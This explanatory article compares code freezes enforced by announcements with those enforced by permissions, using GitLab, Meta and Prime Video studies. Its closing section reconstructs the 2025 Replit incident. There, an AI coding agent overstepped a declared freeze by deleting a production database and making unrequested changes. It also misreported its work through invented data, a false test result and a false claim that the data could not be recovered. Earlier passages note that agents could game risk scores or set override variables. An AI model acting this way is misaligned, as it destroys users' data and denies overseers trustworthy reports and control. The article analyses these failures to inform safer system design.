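# Code Freezes and Change Windows for AI Agents: Instructions Versus Permissions

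## What is a code freeze, and what makes it hold?

A code freeze is a period in which an organisation forbids changes to its code or running systems, except those that someone with authority approves. A change window is a scheduled period outside which nobody may make changes. Both practices are older than AI coding agents (language models that can run commands and edit files), and their written rules mostly address employees. Agents now make many of the same changes. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that its user had declared in chat.

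### The vocabulary of changes

Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running computer services. Hanna and Rance (2011), in *ITIL glossary and abbreviations*, define a change as the addition, modification or removal of "anything that could have an effect on IT services", which includes settings and servers as well as code. Deployment moves new or changed software into production, the live system and data that real users depend on. Teams usually rehearse a deployment in staging, a copy of production that customers do not use. Programmers write the software in a development environment, where controls are typically looser.

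Hanna and Rance define a change window as a regular, agreed time when changes can go ahead with little effect on service. Brandeis University's *ITS Change Window Policy* requires staff to request a window at least fourteen days ahead and schedule it for a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. The window must leave time to test the change and undo it if the test fails. The midweek rule gives staff some working days afterwards to notice problems.

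A typical freeze comes from retail. Athos Commerce, a supplier to online shops, set out its 2025 holiday schedule in *Black Friday and Cyber Monday (BFCM)*. The freeze began on 3 November, the last day a customer's project could go live. A further pause on publishing ran from 17 November to 2 December, the day after Cyber Monday. Critical updates could then go out until the freeze resumed on 19 December, and normal work restarted on 6 January.

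Something urgent may well happen in nine weeks, so a freeze needs an emergency exception, which is a recorded, approved way to make a change that cannot wait. *Change Management*, a public handbook page from the software-development tools company GitLab, has unusually detailed rules for freezes, which GitLab calls production change locks. A soft lock applies every weekend and still lets most new code through if the engineer on call agrees. A hard lock applies at Thanksgiving and over the year-end holidays, and it stops all deployments and infrastructure changes. The standing exception is for a change required by a serious, active incident, which both the engineer on call and the incident manager must approve. Anyone else who wants an exemption has to file a written justification and get a vice-president or a delegate to approve it in a comment.

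Under Stanford University IT's *University IT Freeze Information*, a change that restores a service during a major incident needs no exception approval. During the freeze before the graduation ceremony, staff who make such a change send the incident number to a mailing list instead. Someone who wants an ordinary exception must explain why the change cannot wait, whom it affects and what would happen if it went wrong.

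### Why organisations stop changes

In the *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the company's discipline for running large services, the team's founder reports that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. He gives no count behind the figure, but it explains why teams freeze changes, because a freeze temporarily removes most of the usual causes of failure. Xu (2022), in *Are Code Freezes Still Necessary?*, describes the outage a retailer fears, in which a developer releases a change one morning in peak season and brings down the shop while orders are coming in.

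The figure does not prove that a freeze reduces outages over a whole year, because the delayed changes still have to go out. In April 2023, a hard lock of several days was holding back changes to GitLab.com, which normally received 100 to 200 a day over about five deployments. In GitLab's *2023-04-05* (2023), a request for an approved exception, engineers proposed a few deployments during the lock to avoid a very large one afterward.

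Another reason for a freeze is that outages last longer when engineers are on holiday and can't repair them. The University of Michigan's *Sites Software Environment Freezes* includes both reasons in its definition of a freeze, which keeps systems stable at critical times and keeps staff free to deal with whatever still goes wrong. GitLab declares hard locks only when few staff are available or when its platforms are already unstable. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta has both heavy use and few staff on Black Friday.

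### How an agent makes a change

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as requests to act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use rather than following steps a programmer fixed beforehand. Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition that Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave at a developer conference: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

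Suppose a developer asks an agent why a sales report has gone blank. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, which is the text the model uses to choose its next action. The context includes any standing instructions and the developer's question. The model then asks to use a tool, which is an operation the harness offers, such as running a command or querying a database. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the context, and the model uses the longer text to choose its next action. After a few rounds, the model may have read the report's code, found that a database table lacks a column, and asked for a command that alters the table.

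Whether that command affects a real system depends on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. Cloud providers require them before accepting a deployment, according to GitLab's *Deployment safety*. An agent that runs on a developer's own machine can often use the developer's credentials, and the database then cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. An agent without a production credential cannot alter production directly, even if it misreads its instructions.

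### Four places where a freeze can sit

An organisation that wants the sales-report agent to leave production alone in December can put the freeze in four different places.

| Where the freeze sits | What holds it | Who can break it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement to people | Each reader's compliance | Anyone with ordinary access, by working as on any other day, from defiance or from ignorance |
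| Text in an agent's context | The model's choice of next action | The agent, by requesting a forbidden action that its tools and credentials allow |
| A rule in the agent's harness | The harness declines to carry out the request | The person who runs the agent, by switching off the rule or approving the action; the agent, by using a command that the rule does not match, or by editing the rule if it can write to that file |
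| A refusal by the repository (the store of code), the pipeline (the automated route to production) or the database | The system rejects the change, whoever sends it | An administrator, by lifting the lock; anyone with access to an override, or with a credential for a route that the lock does not cover |

Announcements and text in an agent's context are freezes by instruction, which hold only if the reader complies. Harness rules and system refusals are freezes by permission, which hold whatever the requester intends. The difference is easy to miss in a policy document. Stanford's freeze to protect year-end donations has "no formal restrictions", and the university asks staff to move changes that might interfere. Stanford describes its graduation freeze as "stringently enforced", but the procedure consists of approvals and a review board, which people could still ignore if their access stayed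 the same.

An instruction in an agent's context is weakly enforced and applies only to that agent in that session. A colleague's agent works from different text. A harness rule is enforced more firmly, but its scope is just as narrow. If the rule blocks the usual deployment command, the agent may still be able to run a script that contains the same command, and a person at a terminal doesn't go through the harness.

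When the system itself blocks changes, the freeze applies to everyone who works through that system. In December 2025 the network team at the University of California, Berkeley, locked its firewall-management system over the winter holiday, after an outage and with few staff at work. Administrators could not make configuration changes or commit ones they had already prepared. Schluntz (2026), in *UPDATE ANNOUNCEMENT bSecure Management System Freeze December 18*, asked anyone with an urgent change to contact him directly, so any exception had to go through a person who could judge it.

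Even a lock of this kind can depend partly on an instruction. Runway, GitLab's deployment platform, checks the calendar each time someone tries to deploy and halts the deployment if a change lock is in effect. A service's owner can bypass this check by setting the variable CHANGE_LOCK_OVERRIDE. According to GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, deploying during a hard lock still requires a senior director's approval, even for someone who can set the override. The pipeline therefore stops deployments started by accident or out of habit, but it relies on the owner not to use the override without approval. An agent with permission to set variables in that project could also set the override.

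Runway also has a separate freeze for single services. In GitLab's example, an engineer manually returns a service to an earlier version, and the freeze stops automated deployments from overwriting the repair. Conventional automation has always needed a freeze enforced through permissions, because it cannot read a notice. An agent can read one, which makes it tempting to rely on a notice, as one would with staff.

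### What an announcement assumes about its reader

The rules for announced freezes are written for people, sometimes explicitly. Brandeis University's policy lists employees, contractors, consultants, interns and student workers, but not software. An announcement to these readers can work well, but it depends on several things being true of whoever makes the change.

A code freeze depends first on the notice reaching everyone it covers, so organisations send reminders. Brandeis emails affected users a week, a day and an hour before a change window, and Stanford begins to re-announce its June freeze in April. An agent attends no meetings and has no inbox unless someone gives it one. Unless a person or a program puts the notice into its context, the agent starts work as if there were no freeze.

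The author of a change must also remember the notice. A person who hears about a freeze on Monday will probably still know on Thursday. An agent's working memory is its context, and a new session normally starts with a new one. In a long session, the text may exceed what the model can take in, and the harness then has to drop or summarise the older parts, which may include the notice. While the notice remains in the context, the agent has its exact wording, which most employees would not remember. The assumption that the author will remember the notice is therefore weaker for an agent, and how much weaker depends on the design of the harness.

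Knowing what the freeze covers is harder, for people as well as agents. Abreu and colleagues describe the traditional code freeze, in which a team splits off a version of the code and adds only fixes to it, but others use the term for a pause on releases. Organisations also differ on whether a freeze covers commands that change data but not code. GitLab treats any database script run from a production console as a high-risk change, which even a soft lock blocks. Stanford makes a standing exception for simple, previously confirmed scripts that correct data. Rezolve, a supplier to retailers, says its Christmas freeze covers upgrades, load tests and new features, and does not mention data. An agent may know roughly what a freeze is but not what the local one covers. It also may not know whether the database it is connected to is production or a copy.

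People who are unsure can ask. GitLab names the chat channels for such questions and advises staff to "err on the side of caution". In GitLab's *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, an engineer who could not tell whether a soft lock ruled out deployments asked for clarification before changing either the policy's wording or the dates in the deployment software. UAA IT Services, at the University of Alaska Anchorage, reduces the doubt by refusing changes within the scope of a freeze by default, until someone justifies an emergency. An agent can also ask, if its harness lets it pause and a person is there to reply. If it runs overnight with nobody watching, it has to stop or guess. It also has to recognize that there is something to ask about, and it may not do so when it finds a blank report with an obvious repair.

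Lastly, an announcement depends on people being accountable for what they do. Under UNC-Chapel Hill's *Information Technology Change Management Standard*, an employee who ignores the rules can face discipline up to dismissal, and a contractor can lose the university's business. An agent can't be held accountable this way, because it has no job or contract to lose, and a reprimand typed into the chat only adds text to its context. The consequences fall on the person who ran it or the company that sold it. Accountability can still help earlier, when someone decides which credentials the agent gets and whether to leave it running through the holidays.

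## What did companies learn from freezes on human engineers?

Most published measurements of code freezes come from Meta, where software already blocked engineers' changes before coding agents were a concern. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has published a smaller study. Nearly all the authors work for the companies whose tools they describe, and no study compares a freeze with a randomly chosen control group.

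*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) traces the traditional code freeze to software that shipped on tapes and discs, where a mistake was expensive to correct. That freeze applied to a branch, a version split off from the main code, so everyone else could keep working on the main copy. Meta mostly works without such branches. Its engineers propose code changes, called diffs, and once reviewers accept a diff, its author lands it, which means merging it into the shared codebase from which Meta releases its software. A freeze at Meta therefore holds up ordinary development across the company.

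### From a release team's decision to a blocked diff

Meta's release engineers originally decided what to freeze, according to Abreu and colleagues. Once the company grew too large for any single team to judge every diff, the individual engineers who wrote and reviewed a change decided whether it should go out at a sensitive time.

Mockus and colleagues describe an early practice of avoiding all diffs in "red zones", periods of heavy use when a failure would do the most damage. Meta later enforced the freeze through permissions instead of instructions, by changing its tools to automatically stop every diff in a red zone unless the author had an exception. The paper does not date the change, but places it before the statistical models that Meta was using by July 2023. Engineers objected to the block because it also held up work that could not hurt users, such as changes to internal tools.

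Meta next froze only the dangerous parts of the code. The manager of each area named an expert developer, who listed the folders where a mistake was most likely to cause a severe incident, which Meta calls a SEV. Meta then either blocked or gated any code change that touched a listed folder. Gating means holding a change back automatically until it meets a condition or someone approves it. For a gated change, the programmer had to give a reason for merging it and might also need the expert's approval.

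The lists were crude, since the tool would stop even a harmless edit to a comment if the file was in a listed folder. Experts also had to update the lists by hand and could not easily adjust them to hold back a chosen share of changes. When Mockus and colleagues tested the lists on past data, they found that the lists would have gated 27.3% of diffs and caught about 38% of severe incidents, compared with about 27% if the same number of diffs had been gated at random.

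Meta replaced the lists with the Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely a diff is to cause a severe incident. During a freeze, the tool blocks any diff that scores above a threshold. The author sees the score, the reasons for it and suggested remedies, and can try to make the diff safer or wait until the freeze ends. An author who cannot wait can choose a standard reason and escalate the diff to managers, who may let it land. GitLab's written exemptions work in much the same way, except that Meta's tool blocks the change while the managers decide.

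### How the risk score works

The first version scored individual files. For each file, it used five facts:

- whether an earlier diff to the file had caused a severe incident
- how many times engineers had changed it
- whether it belonged to a group that runs critical services
- how many lines it contained
- how much of it the automated tests covered

Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, combines facts like these in one formula:

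p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is one of the facts, expressed as a number, and each b is a weight fitted to past incidents. The result, p, is the estimated probability that a diff to the file will cause a severe incident. A diff received the score of its riskiest file.

The people who plan a freeze choose what share of diffs to hold. To hold 20%, they run the model on the previous three to six months of changes and set the threshold at the score that the riskiest 20% exceeded. They can therefore make a weekend freeze lighter than a Black Friday freeze without refitting the model.

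A later version scored the diff as a whole and added facts such as the number of files and lines changed and the author's experience with that code. Mockus and colleagues compared both versions with the experts' lists, with each gating 27.3% of diffs. The file model would have caught 56.0% of severe incidents and the diff model 60.8%. The paper's abstract misleadingly describes these gains as un-freezing 2 and 2.5 times more changes. In the results, those numbers are odds ratios for catching incidents while holding the same number of diffs, so no additional changes are released.

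Some of the diff model's weights look backwards, because more reviewers and higher test coverage go with a higher estimated risk. Mockus and colleagues explain that engineers often know which code is dangerous and test and review it more heavily, so the model associates the extra care with the incidents that happen anyway. Meta could not reasonably deploy a tool that seemed to discourage testing. But many of the facts the model uses overlap, so Meta's researchers could choose a set that implied sensible advice without losing much accuracy.

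A score that predicts incidents well may still be a poor target. In the same model, a longer written test plan is associated with lower risk, so an author could get under the threshold by writing a longer plan without doing more testing. An agent whose task was to land the diff could do the same.

### How many incidents a gate would have caught

Abreu and colleagues trained a production version of the regression on earlier changes, then tested it on diffs from one organisation within Meta, dated from July to the start of October 2023. The test period had 181,052 diffs, and 305 of them, or about one in 600, caused a severe incident. The table applies the paper's percentages to those totals.

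| Freeze level | Diffs held | Severe incidents caught | Expected from random gating | Improvement over random | Diffs held per incident caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend (riskiest 5%) | 9,053 | 57 (18.7%) | 15 | 3.7 times | 159 |
| Medium (riskiest 10%) | 18,105 | 85 (27.9%) | 31 | 2.8 times | 213 |
| High (riskiest 50%) | 90,526 | 258 (84.6%) | 153 | 1.7 times | 351 |

The improvement over random gating shrinks as the gate widens, partly because the maximum possible improvement also shrinks. A gate that holds half of all diffs can do at most twice as well as chance, because it would then catch every diff it is meant to catch. At that level, the model did 1.7 times as well as chance, which is close to the maximum. At the 5% level, it did 3.7 times as well, out of a possible 20.

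Nearly all the diffs that the gate held were harmless. Even among the riskiest 5%, only about one in 159 caused a severe incident, so an engineer who thought the tool was wrong about a diff would usually have been right. This helps explain why Meta needed an escalation route and its engineers wanted to know the reasons for a score.

The safer half of the diffs caused only 47 of the 305 incidents. Extending the freeze from the riskier half to a blanket freeze on all diffs would have held another 90,526 changes to prevent those 47 incidents, or more than 1,900 changes per incident. This estimate is rough and hypothetical, since it uses data from ordinary months and assumes that a diff held by the gate does no harm when it lands later.

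Meta has since replaced the regression with a language model. Abreu and colleagues had already tried several, and those not trained specifically to judge risk did worse than the regression at every level of gating. The researchers then trained two of them further on past diffs labelled by whether each had caused a severe incident. They used the probability that the model assigned to the label "1", meaning that the diff had caused one, as the risk score. The better of the two, which had also trained on Meta's past code changes, caught 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5% of severe incidents at the three levels. It also beat the regression in a second organisation whose diffs it had not trained on.

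Meta says on its engineering blog that the current score comes from a fine-tuned version of Llama, the company's own family of language models. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) identifies the version used as Llama3-70B. For accuracy, it cites the earlier result of over 40% of outages caught at the 10% level and gives no new measurement. The percentages in the table therefore describe a retired model, and the current one probably does better.

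The idea has also spread beyond Meta. *DRS-OSS* (2025) presents an open-source risk scorer that runs on a single graphics processor. The paper lists gating changes during a code freeze as one use for such scores.

All these scores apply to diffs, so they don't cover other changes that can cause incidents. Meta reports that configuration changes are another large cause of severe incidents, and it has begun to build separate models for those changes. A gate on landing code also cannot stop a command that someone types directly into a production database, because that person submits no diff.

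### The winter of 2023

The first major test in production came in July 2023, during three days of record traffic at Meta. The file model gated 26% of diffs. Mockus and colleagues report no severe incidents in one place and no major incidents in another. Three days is too short to prove much in either case.

The winter freeze was a longer trial, running in several intervals from mid-November into January. It used the diff model, which gated 16% of diffs. Authors landed 5.7% of all diffs after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, engineers landed 42% more diffs and severe incidents fell by 52%, so severe incidents per landed diff fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.34). Meta's cost of dealing with incidents fell by 47%.

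Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective", but a comparison between two winters can't show how much of the drop in incidents it caused. Traffic, staffing and the mix of projects may have differed, and Meta may have improved reliability in other ways during the year. Some severe incidents start with hardware or network faults, which a gate on code does not prevent. The paper gives percentages without the number of incidents behind them, so it is hard to tell how much of the result could be due to chance. A holiday comparison also leaves out any harm from delayed diffs that landed afterwards.

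Meta's own historical tests suggest that the model accounts for only part of the fall. If the previous winter's freeze used the experts' lists, it would have missed about 61.5% of severe incidents. The diff model would have missed 39.2% while holding the same share of diffs, a reduction of 36%. But the gate in winter 2023 was narrower, and authors landed more than a third of the gated diffs anyway, so the expected reduction is below 36%, well short of the 52% that Meta observed. If the previous freeze was stricter than the lists, the expected reduction is even smaller.

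This estimate does not include the effect of engineers repairing risky diffs before landing them. Some may have done so because the tool showed them the reasons for a high score. Mockus and colleagues mention such repairs as a possible purpose of year-end freezes, but their results do not separate the effect of repairs from the effect of holding diffs back.

The productivity gain is easier to credit to the new policy, because letting low-risk diffs through directly increases the number that can land. Meta acknowledges that its earlier freezes caused "a substantial reduction in productivity". During a major partner event in 2024, its engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped, and the company says the impact on production was minimal. Some of the 42% rise in winter 2023 may reflect engineers writing more code, and Meta does not convert either figure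 into hours or money.

Meta now says the score has helped it eliminate major code freezes. Liu and colleagues give a similar account of a business they call "FAANGCompany", which used to disallow all diffs during major revenue events and now manages risk diff by diff, with exceptions for emergencies. Every author lists Meta as an affiliation, and they cite Meta's earlier work as their own, so the paper is best read as another account of the same change rather than independent confirmation from a second company.

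Liu and colleagues also tried to make the gate easier to accept. Their tool highlights the parts of a diff that the language model weighted most heavily when it scored the diff. In diffs that had caused outages, the top two highlighted blocks included a responsible line 53.85% of the time. Checking those blocks meant reading about a quarter of the changed lines. Of 55 early responses from engineers, 48 were negative. The sample was small and self-selected, but the complaints were specific. For example, engineers objected that the tool highlighted test files and boilerplate.

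### Flagging instead of blocking at Prime Video

Prime Video freezes deployments during live events such as Thursday Night Football, when millions of people are watching and a fault is hard to repair. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, estimate that about 5% of the changes Prime Video deploys to production lead to an incident report, so a blanket freeze delays roughly 19 harmless changes for each harmful one.

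The researchers started with 377 reports of incidents attributed to a change. They used a language model to extract the changes responsible, and experts checked every link in the reports from 2024. After discarding uncertain cases, the researchers had 149 risky changes, which they combined with 2,831 safe ones to preserve the 1:19 ratio. Meta's ratio was about 1:600, presumably in part because the two companies count different events as incidents, so their results are not directly comparable.

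The Prime Video model's 28 inputs describe the change itself, including code complexity and style violations. Unlike Meta's regression, it uses nothing about the author or the history of the code. Kurup and colleagues chose the inputs partly for privacy and partly so that the model would work on new projects. They argue that the same inputs would suit code written by AI, since complexity and style do not depend on who wrote the code. The size of a change was a weak guide to its risk. A model that used only measures of size did much worse than one that used only measures of the code's structure.

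The best model combined many small decision trees. Of the changes it flagged, 92.6% really were risky (its precision), and it flagged 78.8% of all risky changes (its recall). At those rates, it would find about 117 of the 149 risky changes among the 2,980, with about nine false alarms. On a public collection of changes from Apache open-source projects, precision was lower, at 68.9%, and recall was higher, at 87.5%.

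Asking a language model directly gave much weaker results. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the change and its description, the measurements the other model used, some business context and six labelled examples. Recall was similar, at 0.779, but precision was only 0.157. On the same set of changes, it would raise more than 600 false alarms while finding about 116 risky changes. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse, so later models may close some of the gap.

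Abreu and colleagues also found that language models were useful at Meta only after training on the company's own incidents. The two results suggest caution about letting an agent decide whether its change is safe enough to make during a freeze, though neither study tested an agent's judgement of its own work.

The model's precision may fall below 0.926 in live use. Kurup and colleagues split their data without regard to date, so the model could have trained on later changes and been tested on earlier ones. The data also included few risky changes. The researchers plan to run the model silently during live events before anyone relies on it.

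Prime Video plans to flag risky changes for human review and let engineers decide whether to deploy them. Kurup and colleagues argue that a sensitive setting is justified because missing a dangerous change does more harm than reviewing a safe one. The setting they chose still missed about a fifth of the risky changes. With flags alone, those changes would be deployed unexamined, whereas under a blanket freeze a person would probably look at them, because someone has to approve each exception.

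A flag, like a freeze by instruction, works only if the reader acts on it. Engineers at Prime Video can weigh a warning against what they know about the evening's broadcast, but if an agent were the only reader, it could make the change despite the warning.

### Using the score to let changes through

Meta also uses the score to select changes that can land without a person reading them first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta built because reviewers could not keep up. Diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs to AI agents.

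RADAR puts most diffs through a series of checks. It first excludes certain sources and kinds of code, including code subject to financial-reporting rules. It then compares the risk score with a threshold, and a language model reads the diff. To pass, every part of the diff must fall into a category that Meta considers safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A diff that fails any check goes to a human reviewer.

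The thresholds depend on where the diff came from. By default, a diff that a person wrote qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. One of Meta's agents writes changes from prepared prompts called runbooks, each covering a narrow job such as removing unused code. Diffs from approved runbooks qualify if they are among the safest 50%, and diffs from other AI sources qualify if they are among the safest 20%. Meta therefore gives some automated work more freedom than it gives its engineers, but under conditions that the engineers do not face. A runbook must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident, and it has a daily limit on how many diffs it can land. Approved diffs also wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

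A human-written diff under a code freeze is not eligible for RADAR. Adams and colleagues do not list the same condition for diffs from bots, although the ordinary gate on landing may stop those separately. They also report that one organisation has relaxed the risk threshold for bots so far that the risk score no longer restricts them, and relies on the language model's review instead. Meta originally developed the score for that organisation, to let low-risk diffs land during freezes.

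By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other diffs, and engineers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR selects diffs because they look harmless, and such diffs should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so these figures do not show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues note that Meta did not assign diffs to the system at random.

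### How often engineers break a freeze

No one appears to have published figures on how often engineers break an announced freeze. The closest data are Meta's exemption rates from July 2023, when software was already enforcing the freeze. Of all the diffs in the three-day window, 8.8% were gated but landed because their authors selected a pre-approved reason. Authors escalated a further 1.0% for approval, and a little over a quarter of those (0.28% of all diffs) received it. About 17% of diffs had to wait until the window closed.

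A third of the gated diffs landed after the author selected a reason from a menu, without separate approval, so even an enforced freeze can leave much of the decision to the author. The tool may have been unable to check whether the reason was true, and an agent with access to the same menu could also select one. These exceptions were permitted, so they do not indicate how many engineers would have ignored a notice.

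Evidence about other rules is anecdotal. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers in industry who ignored the official review process, or accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". The FreeBSD operating-system project requires review for any nontrivial change, but developers who can commit code have room to interpret what is trivial. The paper gives no rate for either practice, and neither involves a freeze.

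A company could measure how often its engineers break announced freezes by comparing its deployment logs with its freeze calendar and excluding approved exceptions. Until one does, nobody can say whether agents break freezes more or less often than engineers.

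## What happened in the Replit incident of July 2025?

The best-known case of an agent breaking a declared freeze happened during a trial of Replit, a website where people build and publish apps by describing them to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. The customer, Jason Lemkin, described the trial publicly as it went along. He invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, which runs a community and events for people who sell software by subscription. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

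### From the first prototype to the deletion

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's trial of Replit through his posts. On 12 July 2025, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours and loved seeing an app go live at the click of a button. On the seventh day, he was still enthusiastic, although he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days on his latest project.

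Lemkin's mood changed on the eighth day. He complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automated check of one small part of a program). heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes a report in which the agent falsely listed almost every system as working. The agent had also overwritten code and made changes Lemkin had not requested, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Lemkin had the agent write an apology email, which he also found misleading.

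Lemkin tried to stop the changes with instructions. A project file called replit.md contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He also declared a "code and action freeze". According to The Stack, he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It is therefore unclear when the freeze began, or how much other text was in the agent's context at the time of the deletion.

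On the ninth day, the agent reported that the database appeared empty. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during the freeze, and it answered that it had. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, but the agent wrote that the data could not be recovered because rollback did not cover databases and it had destroyed every version. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked.

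Accounts of the date differ by a day. *Replit*, a listing in the AI Incident Database, dates the incident to 18 July. LatestLY's copies of Lemkin's posts carry the same date, including the post announcing the successful rollback. The Register dates that post to 19 July and the seventh day of the trial to 17 July. It may be using a time zone ahead of Lemkin's, in which case he announced both the loss and the recovery on 18 July.

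Lemkin went back to work on the app. On 20 July, by The Register's dates, he posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze. Seconds later, the agent broke the freeze again in their first exchange of the day. This second breach received much less attention than the deletion, but it is relevant to Replit's fixes because it apparently involved changes to code, which a safer database would not prevent.

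Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July. He confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and called the deletion "unacceptable". He also announced several fixes. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Lemkin welcomed the improvements.

### When the agent invented the records

Some accounts suggest that the agent made up data to hide the deletion. According to the headline in SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, the agent deleted the data and then hallucinated a cover-up. SaaStr's own account describes an attempt to conceal the deletion.

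Lemkin's posts support a different order of events. On the eighth day, before he discovered the deletion, he complained about fake data, fake reports and the unit test, and heise gives the same order. The false statement after the deletion was about recovery. When Lemkin asked directly about the deletion, the agent answered yes.

Lemkin also mentioned a database of 4,000 fictional people in a video on LinkedIn, but The Register does not report when the agent created it. It may well be part of the fake data from the eighth day. In the same video, Lemkin recalled telling the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The Register quotes the remark just after mentioning the fictional people, so he may have meant the invented data. SaaStr's account instead connects the eleven warnings with unauthorized code changes during freezes, so it is uncertain how many times he repeated the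 freeze itself.

### Whose word each detail rests on

The known details come from Masad, from Lemkin and from text that the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it. News reports often mix them.

| Detail | Where it comes from | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in development deleted production data | Masad's public statement | Replit has confirmed it |
| Lemkin had forbidden changes without permission | Lemkin's posts and screenshots | Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint, but the full prompts are not public |
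| The agent invented data and misreported a test before the deletion | Lemkin's posts | Only Lemkin vouches for it |
| The rollback restored the data | Lemkin's posts | Masad also said that Replit had backups |
| The agent ran a command called `npm run db:push` | The agent's text, in Lemkin's screenshots | Replit could check it against its logs, but has published none |
| The database held 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent's text | SaaStr repeats the figures in its own account |
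| The agent "panicked" | The agent's text | It does not establish a cause |
| Nobody could recover the data | The agent's text | False |

Replit does not appear to have published the promised post-mortem, which could have filled several of these gaps. The nearest substitute is Masad's interview with Fast Company. Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the interview's opening, which reports that Replit recovered the data and that the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure". Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The two accounts are compatible if he used Replit's rollback function.

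Some coverage repeated the agent's false statement about recovery. Digital Watch described a deletion "without warning or rollback" in *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. California Insider wrote in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

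### Why "panicked" does not explain the deletion

The agent wrote that it ran the command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Fortune reported this as an admission, and SaaStr used it in its explanation of what went wrong. But the agent wrote the sentence afterward, in answer to a question.

The model answered by producing text that was likely to follow the conversation so far, which presumably included the command, its output and Lemkin's complaints. People who admit to a rash act often say they panicked, so the word would fit the conversation just as well if the command had been a routine step. The model could reread what it had done, but it had no log of the computation that led it to choose the command.

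Lemkin's questions also shaped the agent's answers. One question mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze, and the agent's confession repeated all three. When he asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100, but that figure is only the model's response to a request for a number, not a measurement of severity.

Other statements from the same exchange were wrong. The agent said recovery was impossible, but the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using Replit for only about nine days. The phrase could refer to contacts that SaaStr had collected earlier, but it reads more like a stock expression of remorse.

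The agent's explanation also doesn't account for why the database would have looked empty before the command ran. A faulty query could have returned no rows from a full table, in which case the command may have deleted the data. Or an earlier action could have deleted the data, and the agent blamed the wrong one. Determining which happened would require evidence beyond the agent's account, such as database logs.

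The command, `db:push`, was less dramatic than the agent's confession. In projects that use Drizzle, a library for working with databases from code, a script with that name usually changes the database's tables to match their definitions in the code. It can destroy data as a side effect, for example when the definitions no longer include a table. We can't tell from the name alone what the script did in Lemkin's project. If it did what such scripts usually do, the agent may have been attempting an ordinary repair, like the agent in the earlier example that found a blank sales report and asked to alter a table.

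Replit could test these explanations by restoring the session to just before the deletion and running it many times. It could remove the freeze from some runs and the empty query result from others, then count how often the model issued the same command. Nobody has published such a test, so the cause of the agent's choice remains unknown, though it is much clearer why the choice did so much damage.

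### How the agent could reach the live data

Until Replit introduced a fix, each app used a single database for both development and live customer data. Replit acknowledged this in the opening of its announcement of the fix, which is reproduced by PulseAugur, a collector of company blog posts. SaaStr writes that its team never imagined the two would share a database.

Sharing one database between development and the live app had some appeal for beginners. An app's code expects particular tables and columns in its database, so with two databases, someone has to repeat every structural change to the development database in the live one. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a post on Replit's blog, explains that sharing one database made changes simpler but risked problems with deployments. The agent had to create and alter tables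 to build an app, so it needed write access to the single shared database.

In Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases* explains that an app finds its data by reading a setting called DATABASE_URL, which contains the database's address and a password. The agent's sessions and the published app now have different values for this setting. On the older system, development and production shared a database, so the password the agent used for everyday work also gave it access to the live data.

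The freeze left that access as it was. The sequence below follows from the general design of an agent and from what Lemkin and Masad reported:

1. Lemkin declared the freeze in words, and the harness passed them to the model as part of its context, along with the directive in replit.md.
2. The agent kept the same tools, so it could still edit files and run commands.
3. It kept the same database password, which still allowed it to change and delete data.
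4. The model chose its next action from a context that now included the freeze. The words may have made a forbidden command less likely, but the command was still available.
5. The harness carried out the command. SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture, so there was no rule at this point to stop it.
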